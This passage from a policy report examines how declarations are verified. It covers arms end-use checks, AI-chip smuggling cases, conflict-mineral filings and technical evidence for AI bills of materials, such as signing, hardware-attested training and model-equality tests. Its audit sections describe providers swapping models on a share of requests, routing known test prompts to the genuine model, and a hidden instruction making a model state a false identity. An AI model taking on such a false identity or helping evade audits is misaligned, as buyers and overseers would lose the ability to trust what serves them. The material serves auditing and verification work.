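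None of these percentages is a rate for all buyers. Officials concentrate on licenses with unfamiliar foreign parties, sensitive technology or unusual shipping patterns, according to National Law Review. They should therefore find more problems than a random sample would. The selection also changes from year to year, with East Asia and the Pacific accounting for 19% of new checks in 2024 and 37% in 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The fall in the unfavorable share from 36% to 27% may reflect a different selection, better compliance or both.

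Regional figures are even less reliable. The share of checks with unfavorable results in South and Central Asia rose from 17% to 50%, but officials began only about six checks there in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

The State Department also has to follow up when foreign governments misuse American weapons. In February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The State Department had reported only three violations to Congress since 2019. GAO found that the department could not show it had assessed most of the known incidents, so that count is a poor measure of how often buyers break their promises.

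### Commerce's inspectors

AI chips have both civilian and military uses, so the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls their export. The bureau checks some foreign buyers before it issues a license and visits some after shipment.

The department's inspector general, Commerce OIG (2026), found serious weaknesses in how the bureau handled the results. The bureau had no detailed procedures for end-use checks, and its records were at risk of being lost because it had no central archive. Inspectors did not submit evidence they collected to supervisors for review, and staff did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavorable check.

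The audit covered shipments to Russia and Belarus, and it also criticized how the bureau chose high-risk shipments to check, according to Commerce OIG. It does not measure how many AI chips smugglers divert. But the same bureau polices both trades, so a missing procedure or archive probably affects both.

GAO found a possible conflict of interest in firearms inspections, because the bureau sometimes relies on Commerce staff whose main job is to promote American exports. An employee might introduce an American company to a foreign gun distributor and later have to inspect that distributor, which could damage the sale.

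### False buyers for AI chips

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into the smuggling of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which companies use to train and run AI models. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of these chips, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and their destinations.

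Prosecutors alleged that others in the network bought chips through intermediaries who falsely listed customers in the United States, Taiwan, Thailand and elsewhere. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "Sandkyan". Naming a false customer is especially useful when the real customer would need a license and the false one would not, because no licensing officer then examines the sale.

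All of these exports took place in fiscal year 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* credits export controls with ensuring that sensitive goods "were not diverted to parties of concern". The guilty pleas contradict that statement, unless it refers only to goods the bureau had licensed.

Inspectors can be deceived too. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people over AI servers that a Southeast Asian company had ordered as the supposed end user. They allege that the defendants had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, then put nonworking replicas in a warehouse for auditors to count. An auditor can detect such replicas by switching on a sample of the servers and checking their serial numbers electronically, but this takes much longer than counting boxes.

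The false papers did not keep these chips out of China, but they are useful to investigators. They name a buyer whose address an inspector can visit. If the buyer is absent, or lacks the electricity supply to run the servers it ordered, the inspector has grounds to stop the next shipment. The signed paper also gives prosecutors a specific statement to disprove in court, as MORSECORP's cybersecurity score did. A declaration can serve both purposes even if it is false, provided somebody follows it up.

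In January 2026 Commerce began to consider applications to sell chips up to about the H200's level to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Exporters have to certify several things that differ greatly in how easily Commerce can check them:

| What the exporter must show | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| Sales to China stay within half the volume sold to US customers, measured in computing power | The exporter's sales records |
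| The sale will not delay orders from US customers | The exporter's order book |
| The chip's performance is within the limits | Tests by an independent laboratory in the United States |
| The Chinese buyer screens its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use | Mostly the buyer's records in China |

Only the laboratory test requires an outside body to check the exporter's claim before the license is granted. The screening requirement matters most for end use and is the hardest to check, because the exporter has to vouch for how a customer will behave after delivery, usually based on what the customer has told it.

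### Locating a chip after the sale

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location.

In one proposed method, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to travel there and back, so if the reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the server sends the number, the chip can be at most 150 × *t* kilometers from the server.

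Suppose an exporter declares that its chips are in a data center in Singapore. If a trusted server in the city queries a chip and gets a signed reply after four milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometers and cannot be in mainland China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least about 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply is strong evidence of the chip's location as long as the signing key is still inside the chip.

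A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays. A chip that never replies may be in a smuggler's warehouse, or its owner may have disconnected it. Officials would have to treat a missing reply as a reason to inspect, as Blue Lantern does. They would also have to repeat the test, because a chip that replied from Singapore in March could be on a ship in April.

In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that could report a chip's location, but customers would choose whether to install it, and a smuggler would have no reason to.

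Even a compulsory timing test would show only where a chip is. The Singapore data center could rent its chips over the internet to a company in China that could not legally import them. Every chip would still respond within four milliseconds, and the address on the certificate would still be correct. Finding out who was using the chips would require the data center's customer records.

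## Conflict-mineral disclosures

An end-use certificate states where goods will go. US law also requires many companies to declare where some of their materials came from. Origin is often harder to establish, because the metal in a phone has usually passed through several companies that the phone's maker has never dealt with.

Congress created the duty to disclose conflict minerals in section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It wanted to cut off the money that armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) were making from mines, for example by taxing the miners. The section covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies with publicly traded shares, wrote the detailed rule in 2012, and companies first reported in 2014. According to Kavanagh's *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO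 says*, a company that finds it has financed a militia only has to report it and faces no sanction.

### From product to audit

The SEC's *Disclosing the Use of Conflict Minerals* (2012) presents the rule as a series of decisions:

1. **The product.** The rule applies if one of the four metals is necessary to make a product or to make it work. It covers products that other firms manufacture to the company's order, but not generic goods that merely carry its brand.
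2. **The origin inquiry.** The company must try in good faith to learn whether the metal came from the DRC or a neighboring country. If it has no reason to think so, or the metal is scrap, it describes its inquiry on a short document called Form SD and stops.
3. **Due diligence.** Otherwise it must investigate the metal's source and the companies that handled it, following a recognized framework.
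4. **The report.** It attaches its findings to Form SD and posts them online. The 2012 rule also made it label its products "DRC conflict free" or "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". For the first two years, or four for smaller companies, it could choose "DRC conflict undeterminable".
5. **The audit.** An independent private auditor examines the report, unless the company chose "undeterminable".

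This audit would have checked whether the company had planned its investigation according to the framework and had done what it described, but it would not have traced any metal. A company could have passed even if it sent out every questionnaire and got nothing useful back.

### One questionnaire on its way to the smelter

Suppose a company makes handheld barcode scanners, which contain tantalum capacitors. It buys circuit boards from an assembler, which buys the capacitors from a distributor. The distributor gets them from a manufacturer, which buys its tantalum from smelters, the plants that turn ore into metal.

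The scanner company's compliance officer sends the assembler the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, a standard form on which suppliers name the smelters that processed the metal in their products. The assembler passes it to the distributor, which replies that it makes nothing and need not take part. The assembler then writes to the capacitor manufacturer, which lists 12 smelters for its whole catalog, although the scanner's capacitors contain metal from only two.

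The officer looks up the 12 smelters in an audit program that checks where smelters buy their ore, and all have passed. But smelters treat their sources as trade secrets, so this program, like some real ones, publishes only a combined list of countries for all its members. The list includes Rwanda, which borders the DRC, so she has reason to believe that the tantalum may have come from the region. Because she has no way to find out whether it did, she reports that she could not determine its origin.

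Nobody in this chain lied. The officer lacks information about her own product, like a vendor that licenses a chatbot without knowing whose model it uses, but the information she needs is several suppliers away.

Real companies describe the same problems. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) estimates that 95% of the companies that filed in 2023 had surveyed their suppliers. Of all filers, 66% reported complex supply chains or a lack of information about specific products, and 43% reported incomplete or inaccurate replies. The shipbuilder HII (2026) reported that it could not determine which countries its metals came from or which plants processed them.

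### The GAO series

Congress told GAO to review the rule regularly. For the years below, GAO estimated what companies concluded after due diligence:

| Filing year | Could not determine the source | Could say whether armed groups benefited |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 67% | about 3% |
| 2022 | 53% | less than 15% |
| 2023 | 62% | 15% |

The 2015 figures come from GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016), and the 53% figure comes from GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2023). The estimates for 2022 and 2023 come from samples of 100 filings, with a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so the first column shows no clear trend. The rise from 3% to 15% in the second column is more likely to be real.

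Every company in that 15% reported that its metal had not benefited armed groups, and no company in the sample reported that its metal had. Yet the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute, found armed groups at 29% of the 829 mines it visited in eastern DRC between 2021 and 2023. Some companies may have bought only from mines without armed groups. But a company whose metal had funded a militia would rarely have the evidence to know it, so it would usually report that it could not tell.

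Companies were often less certain after investigating further. After the initial inquiry in 2023, 33% could not tell whether their metals might have come from the region. Of those that then carried out due diligence, 62% could not determine the origin, and none concluded that the metals had come from elsewhere. Determining the origin requires evidence, whereas the initial inquiry requires only a reason for suspicion.

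Most of these companies were probably truthful, because few would invent such an unflattering answer. But "could not determine" is also the answer that takes the least work, and GAO counted what companies reported without testing whether they could have found out more. GAO's last report under the act, in 2024, covered the 2023 filings.

### How the audit disappeared

The National Association of Manufacturers sued the SEC over the rule. In 2014 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government could not make companies state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court reaffirmed this after a rehearing, in *Natl Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al v. SEC, et al* (2015).

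US courts apply a lenient standard to rules that require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts in their advertising. The majority held that this standard did not apply because the statements were not advertising. It added that the rule would fail even under that standard, because the label implied moral guilt, compelling a company "to confess blood on its hands", and because the SEC had no proof that the disclosures would reduce the violence. Judge Srinivasan dissented, arguing that companies with public shareholders already have to disclose many kinds of facts about their products, and that a metal's country of origin is another such fact.

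The 2014 ruling struck down only the compelled description, so companies still had to inquire, investigate and report. Two weeks later, SEC staff issued guidance that removed most of the auditing. Companies no longer had to use any of the three labels, and they needed an audit only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free".

In 2023, none of the 100 companies in GAO's sample made it. Of all 1,017 filers, seven submitted an audit, and 114 cited the staff guidance as their reason for not submitting one.

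In April 2017 the staff went further and said they would not recommend enforcement against a company that filed only the short Form SD, even if the rule also required it to investigate and attach a report (Posner, 2017). The statement came from staff, so the commissioners could still enforce the full rule. It remained in place for this year's filings, due June 1. Companies must still make the origin inquiry and file Form SD, and most also attach the longer report, partly from habit, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

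The Commerce Department was supposed to check the auditors, but by July 2016 it had assessed none of the ten audits that companies had filed in 2014 and 2015. Its officials told GAO they lacked the expertise. Commerce later reviewed the 19 audits from 2016, then stopped work pending a revision of the SEC's rule. In 2021 it could not confirm how many audits companies had filed in the previous three years. In February 2026 it reported no further action.

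Conflict-mineral filings fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose slightly in 2023. SEC officials pointed to mergers and to companies leaving the stock market. Industry representatives told GAO that some companies may not file because they expect no enforcement.

### Why the smelter is the place to check

As official checking declined, private programs did much of the useful checking at the smelters. GAO calls smelters and refiners a "choke point" because relatively few plants process these metals for the whole world. If 1,000 companies each question 200 suppliers, they send 200,000 forms, but 300 audits cover the same supply if all the metal comes from 300 plants. An auditor at the plant can also examine purchase records and unprocessed ore, which the smelter's customers can't do after it has melted ore from many mines together.

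The Responsible Minerals Assurance Process is the largest program that GAO describes. Outside assessors examine how a smelter manages its buying and where its ore comes from, then list the smelters that meet the standard. About 79% of the companies that filed in 2023 used data from such programs. Some act on the results, and one told the SEC that it had removed every smelter that did not conform. Large buyers can also inspect smelters themselves. Intel reported 40 on-site reviews, according to The Intercept (2017).

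A company can know that all its smelters passed an audit and still be unable to name any country of origin on Form SD. For a customer who wants to avoid financing militias, the audit result is more useful than the country of origin.

Smelters mostly rely on documents to show where ore came from, which sellers can forge. Participation in the programs is also voluntary. Some smelters have left, and some argue that they need not take part because the US rule doesn't cover many of their customers.

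### Tags from the wrong mine

Workers in "bag-and-tag" schemes link ore to a mine by bagging it with a numbered tag at an approved site. The number goes with the ore to the exporter, and smelters use the records to satisfy their auditors.

The tags can be genuine but carry false information, much like the end-use certificate that Ivory Coast's head of state signed for ammunition bound for Liberia. In April 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used scheme had let sellers tag minerals from unapproved mines, some controlled by armed groups, as coming from approved ones. United Nations investigators reported in December 2023 that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu province, and that smugglers were taking minerals from there to Rwanda.

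The schemes give buyers information they would otherwise lack. One organization logged 1,613 alleged incidents in a year, from bribery to militia attacks, and rated 159 of them highly serious. That total depends on how closely people were watching as well as on how much went wrong. Mines are also inspected less than the system assumes. A Congolese official told GAO that teams had visited only about two-thirds of the country's small-scale mines between 2017 and 2021.

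Gold largely escapes the schemes because it is valuable in small amounts, easy to carry and easy to melt, and because smuggling it avoids tax. IMPACT, a nongovernmental organization, estimated that exporting gold legally from small Congolese mines cost 12% or 19% of its value, depending on the province. Most of this gold leaves through neighboring countries, usually for Dubai. Metalor, a refiner, and the University of Lausanne have developed a test that compares gold's chemical profile with samples from known mines, so unlike a tag, it does not depend on what the seller writes down.

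### Violence around the mines

GAO estimated the law's effect on violence by comparing parts of eastern DRC that the law was likely to affect strongly with parts it was likely to affect less, from 2004 to 2022. It controlled for mineral prices, rainfall and past violence, among other things. It found no reduction in violence. In the average strongly affected territory with small-scale gold mines, the chance of a violent event in a given month rose by between 43% and 95%, compared with the average before the law.

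Most academic studies that GAO cites agree:

| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim (2017) | More looting and violence against civilians before 2013, and some battles moved toward gold mines |
| Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) | In a territory with a typical number of gold mines, more fighting, more looting and more attacks on civilians |
| Bloem (2023) | The chance of conflict roughly doubled through 2016, and mines for the other three metals lost 42% to 51% of their workers |
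| Baik and colleagues (2024) | After filings began, conflict became less likely around mines for the other three metals and more likely around gold mines |

This is probably because militias moved to the metal that was hardest to trace, and miners who lost their jobs had more reason to join them.

These results are stronger evidence against the law as a whole than against the disclosures. Most of the studies measure change from the law's passage in July 2010, almost four years before any company filed a report. In September 2010, the Congolese president banned mining in three eastern provinces for half a year, and some buyers abandoned the region. Parker and Vadheim's results end before the first filing. Baik and colleagues, who measured change from 2014, found the most favorable result, though only for traceable metals.

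Other evidence suggests that tracing helped locally. A 2020 study found that households near mines with tracing schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers, though they did not feel safer. By 2023, soldiers, armed groups or criminal networks interfered at 35% of small-scale mines for tin, tantalum and tungsten, compared with 55% for gold. Experts told GAO they would not expect a disclosure rule alone to end a conflict in which militias also make money from roadblocks, timber and kidnapping. The SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change its conclusions.

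The D.C. Circuit cited an estimate that companies spent about $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance in 2014, an average of roughly $537,000 and 4,500 hours for each company that filed.

Critics have used this record to argue for abolishing the rule. A House committee approved a repeal bill 30 to 24 in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 7085* (2026). In June the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked the president to end, revise or waive the requirements, arguing that the rule had driven American firms out of Central Africa and left the region's minerals to China. They are right that the filings seldom reveal whether metal financed a militia. But they also blame the rule for the looting that Parker and Vadheim measured, which happened before companies had to report anything.

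Repeal would end forms that mostly list what companies don't know about their minerals. It could also weaken the smelter audits, which depend on customers asking for them. One industry representative told GAO that buyers may already be putting less pressure on smelters to take part, while another thought companies would keep reporting for fear of losing business. European importers of the same four metals would still have a reason to ask for audits, because an EU regulation has covered their sourcing since January 2021.

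## Technical evidence that can back a declaration

A model's weights don't reveal its training data, so most evidence of how a developer made the model has to come from the machines that trained it.

Suppose the booking company declares in its AIBOM, "Our assistant runs model M, which we trained on dataset D." The company made M by further training a public model on D, a collection of old patient messages. The clinic needs to check both which model answers its patients and how the company made that model.

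### Signed files and build records

The simplest evidence is a signature on the model. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which a developer lists every file in a model with its hash and signs the list. According to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog this way since March 2025. A customer downloads the model, its signature and Nvidia's public certificate, and a free program checks that they match.

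If the clinic has a copy of M, it can use the same check to confirm that the booking company published exactly those files, but it learns nothing about D. The signing group planned in 2025 to add training-data sources to the format, but a company that signs its own list of sources is still vouching for itself.

A build record connects a file to its inputs. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a common format, which names the file by its hash and attaches a claim about it, such as which program produced it and from what. Anyone can write such a claim, so its value depends on who generates and signs it. SLSA's *Build*, part of a security framework for software, sets out three levels:

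| Level | Who makes the record | How hard it is to fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer's build system, perhaps without a signature | "Trivial to bypass or forge" |
| 2 | A hosted platform, which signs it | Takes a deliberate attack, possibly an easy one |
| 3 | A hardened platform that keeps its signing key away from customers' programs | Beyond most attackers |

The levels are for software packages, but a training run is similar, since it turns data and a base model into new weights. If the booking company trains M on its own computer and produces a level 1 record, the clinic has little more than another self-attestation. At level 2, the platform signs the record.

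VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* warns that a list of declared inputs does not rule out that a tool read an undeclared one, and that even level 3 treats completeness as best effort.

The clinic also can't check the record by repeating the training, the way it might check an SBOM by regenerating it. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that the same code and data can produce different weights on each run, and that retraining a large model costs too much.

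### AIBOMs written by the training machine

Five research teams have built prototypes that write the record while the model trains:

| System | Who or what vouches for the record | Tested on | Reported extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | The operator of the training platform | Small image and table models | 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job |
| AICert | The cloud provider, through a virtual security chip | Further training of existing models | None reported |
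| Laminator | An Intel processor | Models of up to 15 million parameters | At most 0.32% for training |
| Atlas | An Intel processor, plus a public log | Further training of two language models | Under 8% for training |
| PAL\*M | An Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU | Language models of up to 8 billion parameters | At most 2.3% for further training |

AIBoMGen, by Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), uses no secure hardware. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings, and the platform trains the model in a fixed workflow. The platform hashes every input and output, then signs the AI bill of materials (AIBOM) with its own key. Signing took about as long after 13 seconds of training as after 231 seconds, so it would add almost no time to a long run.

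The platform can attest to the process only because customers cannot run their own code on it, which rules out most real projects. It could not produce a chatbot like M, for example, because AIBoMGen currently accepts only a few approved kinds of TensorFlow job. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform, which would give the clinic a signer with no stake in the sale.

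Secure hardware lets developers keep their own code, because the processor hashes whatever program they load. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe a method that the booking company could use as follows:

1. It starts a virtual machine whose memory the rest of the server cannot read or change. The processor hashes the program inside.
2. The program loads the public base model and the messages in D, and hashes them as they arrive.
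3. It trains M on an Nvidia GPU, which supplies signed evidence of its own configuration, and then hashes the finished weights.
4. The processor signs all these hashes with a key that the company cannot reach.
5. The clinic checks the signature and compares the hashes with those it expects.

When M later answers a patient, the same hardware can sign a second record containing the hashes of the model, the question and the answer. If both records contain the same model hash, the clinic can trace the answer to M, and M to D, without receiving the weights. The AIBOM's model hash alone does not allow this when a product runs on the vendor's servers.

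The slowdown depends on how much work each record covers. For one question to an 8-billion-parameter model, the total time rose from 15 to 43 seconds, almost entirely because the machine had to hash the whole model. In a 50-question chat, it hashed the model only once, and the extra work took 11% of the total time. Hashing data can also be slow. Training programs read data records from disk in random order, so Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each one as it loads and combine the hashes in a way that ignores the order. That lengthened one data-preparation job from 236 to 379 seconds.

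Small models have a similar problem. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) found that signing a single answer could take about 40 times as long as producing it. They reduced the extra time for their smallest model from 30 milliseconds to less than one by having the hardware certify an ordinary software key, which then signed the answers.

In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) add a log that a provider can add records to but not delete them from. Each record includes the hash of the previous one, so a missing stage would be detectable. They call their 8% figure preliminary, and their prototype could not yet obtain signed evidence from a GPU.

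The clinic also has to trust that Intel and Nvidia built their chips correctly and protected their keys, which these percentages don't reflect. Chantasantitam and colleagues and Spoczynski and colleagues leave physical attacks out of their threat models, but the booking company might own the server and so have physical access to it. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite a history of flaws in Intel's secure hardware as a reason to start without it.

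### A true record with the wrong label

Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* explains that AICert certifies only that a machine ran certain code on certain data, and that somebody must check the code and the data independently. Millet made a broader claim in *AICert v1.0*, announcing that AI providers could now prove they had not trained a model on copyrighted data.

AICert hashes the training files, but a hash doesn't reveal whether a file contains a copyrighted novel. Someone with access to the files could read them and check that the hashes match, but AICert covers only further training of a base model, so the base model's original data would remain unknown.

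The booking company could exploit the same gap without forging anything. If its contract bans models from a certain developer, the company could train one of that developer's models for an hour on an office computer, save the result as "our-base-v1", and then train that file on D in secure hardware. The signed record would correctly list the hash of "our-base-v1", but that hash would match no public model. If the company had started from the developer's unaltered file, the clinic could have recognized the hash.

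D could be equally misleading, because its hash would still be correct if the company had used the banned model to write half the messages. Each record covers one run on one machine, so it can show that the company used what it listed but cannot rule out that the company used the banned model beforehand.

### Testing the answers from outside

A clinic that receives no signed records can still test a service by examining its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a method for testing services that claim to run a public model, which requires a trusted copy of that model as a reference.

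1. Choose 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues used short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked for a continuation.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the service and ten from the reference, or 250 from each. Cut each answer to 50 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and count the positions where both have the same token.
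4. Average the counts for reference pairs (*R*), service pairs (*S*) and mixed pairs (*C*). The distance is *R* + *S* − 2*C*.
5. Shuffle all the answers to each prompt into two random groups and recalculate the distance, 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the service differs from the reference.

In an invented example, reference answers agree with one another at 12 positions on average, service answers at 14, and mixed pairs at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be nearly equal and the distance close to zero. The limit of 50 in 1,000 means the test wrongly flags an honest service about 5% of the time.

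Other researchers have since tried this test and newer ones on services that differ in known ways. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, focused on providers that serve a compressed copy of the model, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also measured false alarms when an honest provider only changes its settings.

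| What differed from the reference | Share flagged | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another family | 100% | Gao and colleagues |
| Another model in the Llama family | 75–76% | Gao and colleagues |
| A compressed or watermarked copy | 77% (median) | Gao and colleagues |
| A compressed copy of a smaller model | Under 20% | Cai and colleagues |
| A different base model | 78% | *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* |
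| Same model, slightly more or less random answers | 8% | *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* |
| Same model, different reasoning effort | 61% | *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* |

The last row is the biggest problem for anyone accusing a provider of swapping models, because the test was only about 1.3 times as likely to flag a swap as a change in how long the same model reasoned. A flag can show that something changed, but the tester would need other evidence to call it substitution.

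Simpler methods do worse against compressed copies of models. Cai and colleagues trained programs to tell originals from compressed versions by writing style, but the programs were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name rarely revealed its size or whether it was compressed, and a hidden instruction could often make it give a false identity.

A dishonest provider can also swap models for only some requests. If it sends a share *ρ* of them to a cheaper model, the expected distance in Gao and colleagues' test is multiplied by *ρ*². If it swaps one request in ten, the distance of 6 falls to 0.06, which the test is unlikely to detect with 250 answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats small shares as the economically important case, since the provider saves money while most answers stay the same. Cai and colleagues note that a provider could also recognize well-known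 test prompts and send those to the real model.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama services from commercial providers, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. At a 5% threshold, chance would explain only one or two of those. Some differed from the original more than an entirely different model would have, but the test could not distinguish a cheaper model from a faulty installation.

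*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer access to well-known models. One provider's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answers on mathematics and science tests differed statistically from OpenAI's, and a separate fingerprinting method also found deviations. The researchers caution that a service could pass the statistical comparison without serving the model faithfully, because it covers only the answers they sampled.

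These tests would help the clinic much less. M is the booking company's private model, so only the declarant has a reference copy. The clinic also reaches M through the assistant, whose hidden instructions affect every answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that customers of hosted models usually control neither the prompts nor the settings, and tries to identify a model from the summaries of its reasoning. The clinic could still save answers on the day the company signs its declaration and compare them with answers a year later. A large difference would be a reason to ask whether the company had replaced M.

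### Tests of descent

A customer of Cursor would have wanted to know whether Composer 2 descended from Kimi K2.5. An equality test can't show this, because further training changes a model's answers. Gao and colleagues detected a difference more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) is about whether one model descends from another. One approach would be to measure whether the suspect model's answers are closer to those of the alleged parent than to those of unrelated models. Gao and colleagues' measurements give this some support, since models from the same family resembled one another more than models of the same size did. They suggest that shared training data may explain the resemblance. If so, two companies that trained on similar data could have models that look related even though neither used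 the other's weights. A close match would therefore justify a question to the vendor but would not prove descent.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the booking company prove which weights produced an answer without revealing them, and without asking the clinic to trust a chip maker. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string that, like a hash, fixes M's weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights give that answer when applied to the patient's question.

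Checking the proof is quick, but producing it is slow:

| What the proof covers | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| One token, with a general-purpose system | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds |
| One pass through the model, with zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| One inference, with zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| One pass over 512 tokens, with zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
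| One pass over 512 tokens, with zkLLMPoT | 125 million | 16 seconds |

The top two figures come from *DiFR* (2025), which cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days if every token needed a separate proof. The newest figures, from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), suggest rapid progress, though different hardware and test conditions may explain part of the difference. Even 131 seconds per answer would be too slow for a patient waiting in a chat window, but a company could prove a random sample of past answers overnight.

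Faster proof methods check less of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compared zkLLM, which it measured at 388 seconds, with a protocol that reveals only the values along a path through the network. Committing to the computation takes about six milliseconds and the customer's check takes about 12, but the proof grows from 183 kilobytes to about 3.4 megabytes. A single check covers only part of the computation, so it may miss a change elsewhere.

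Proofs of training are much further from practical use. Duddu and colleagues cite an experiment with logistic regression, a statistical model far simpler than any chatbot, in which one pass over about 262,000 records took 72 seconds, including the proof.

The label problem also remains. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, but the customer must still compare the commitment with the model's announced identity. If the booking company commits to another developer's weights and announces them as M, every proof will pass.

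### What can support each AIBOM entry

| AIBOM entry | Best evidence in December 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and publisher of a downloadable model | Model signing | Everything about how the developer made it |
| Model behind a hosted product | Signed record from secure hardware, or an outside test if the model is public | Answers without a record, or occasional swaps |
| Base model | Record of the training run that lists the starting file | Training before that run |
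| Name and hash of a dataset | Record of the training run | Whether the content matches the name |
| Training method and settings | Record of the training run | Earlier runs |
| What happens to users' data | Signed hash of the program that handles it, if someone reads the code | Copies outside that machine |
| Origin, collection method and sensitivity of data | None | All of it |
| Time taken to resolve incidents | None | All of it |

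Only the evidence in the top row is in routine commercial use. Nvidia's customers can check a signature today, but the five training systems are prototypes, so few vendors could give a buyer their records. Outside tests need no cooperation, but they work best for public models, whose developers have usually disclosed the most already.

No method supports a negative declaration about the company as a whole. The booking company can use signed records to show that M produced the answers they cover, but it cannot show that it used no other model to write its training data, its code or its unsigned answers.

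The rows with no evidence concern events that happened away from the training machine. A computer can hash 10,000 patient messages, but the hashes don't show whether the patients consented to their use. Duddu and colleagues leave such facts to an outside certifier, who signs a statement about the dataset that a buyer can read alongside the hardware's record. To sign it honestly, the certifier would have to see the consent forms.

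## Audits, inspections and penalties

The booking company has little reason to pay a certifier to read its patients' consent forms unless buyers treat a missing certificate as a bad sign. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out when buyers would do that, and their main condition is that buyers can check sellers' claims.

### When silence counts against a vendor

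Suppose five vendors have each trained a model on patient messages. The share of patients who consented is 100% at one vendor and 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% at the others. Each vendor may publish its figure or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one, because buyers can check. Buyers pay more for a higher share.

1. If all five stay silent, buyers assume the average, 50%. The vendors at 100% and 75% would do better by publishing, so they publish.
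2. The three silent vendors now average 25%, so the vendor at 50% publishes.
3. The last two average 12.5%, so the vendor at 25% publishes.
4. Buyers conclude that the only silent vendor is at 0%.

Four vendors have made disclosures although no law requires it. If buyers could not check the claims, all five vendors would claim 100%, and buyers would learn nothing from it.

The argument also assumes that every vendor knows its own figure and that buyers know this. A vendor can honestly stay silent if its chatbot supplier never told it whose model the chatbot uses. So can a New York employer whose hiring tool falls outside the bias-audit law. The State Department can count a company's silence against it in Blue Lantern checks because the department has asked that company a direct question.

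### When a lie pays

Most AI declarations are compulsory, so a vendor must either tell the truth or lie. Suppose a vendor can gain $2 million from a contract by falsely declaring that its product contains no banned model. If the government catches the lie, the vendor repays the $2 million and pays $6 million more. If the chance of being caught is *q*, the vendor's expected gain from lying, in millions of dollars, is 2(1 − *q*) − 6*q*, or 2 − 8*q*, which is positive only if *q* is below 25%.

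In general, a lie that gains *G* and risks an extra penalty *P* pays while the chance of being caught is below *G* / (*G* + *P*). The smaller the chance, the larger the penalty has to be:

| Chance of being caught | Extra penalty at which a $2 million lie breaks even |
|---|---|
| 50% | $2 million |
| 25% | $6 million |
| 10% | $18 million |
| 5% | $38 million |
| 1% | $198 million |

A legislature can easily raise a penalty, but a $38 million fine would already bankrupt a twenty-person firm, so its owner has no more to lose from a $198 million one. For small firms, only a higher chance of being caught adds much deterrence.

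That chance depends on how often inspectors check and how often they find the lie when they do. They would need to visit one vendor in four if they always found it, and one in two if they missed half the lies.

### Income that somebody else reports

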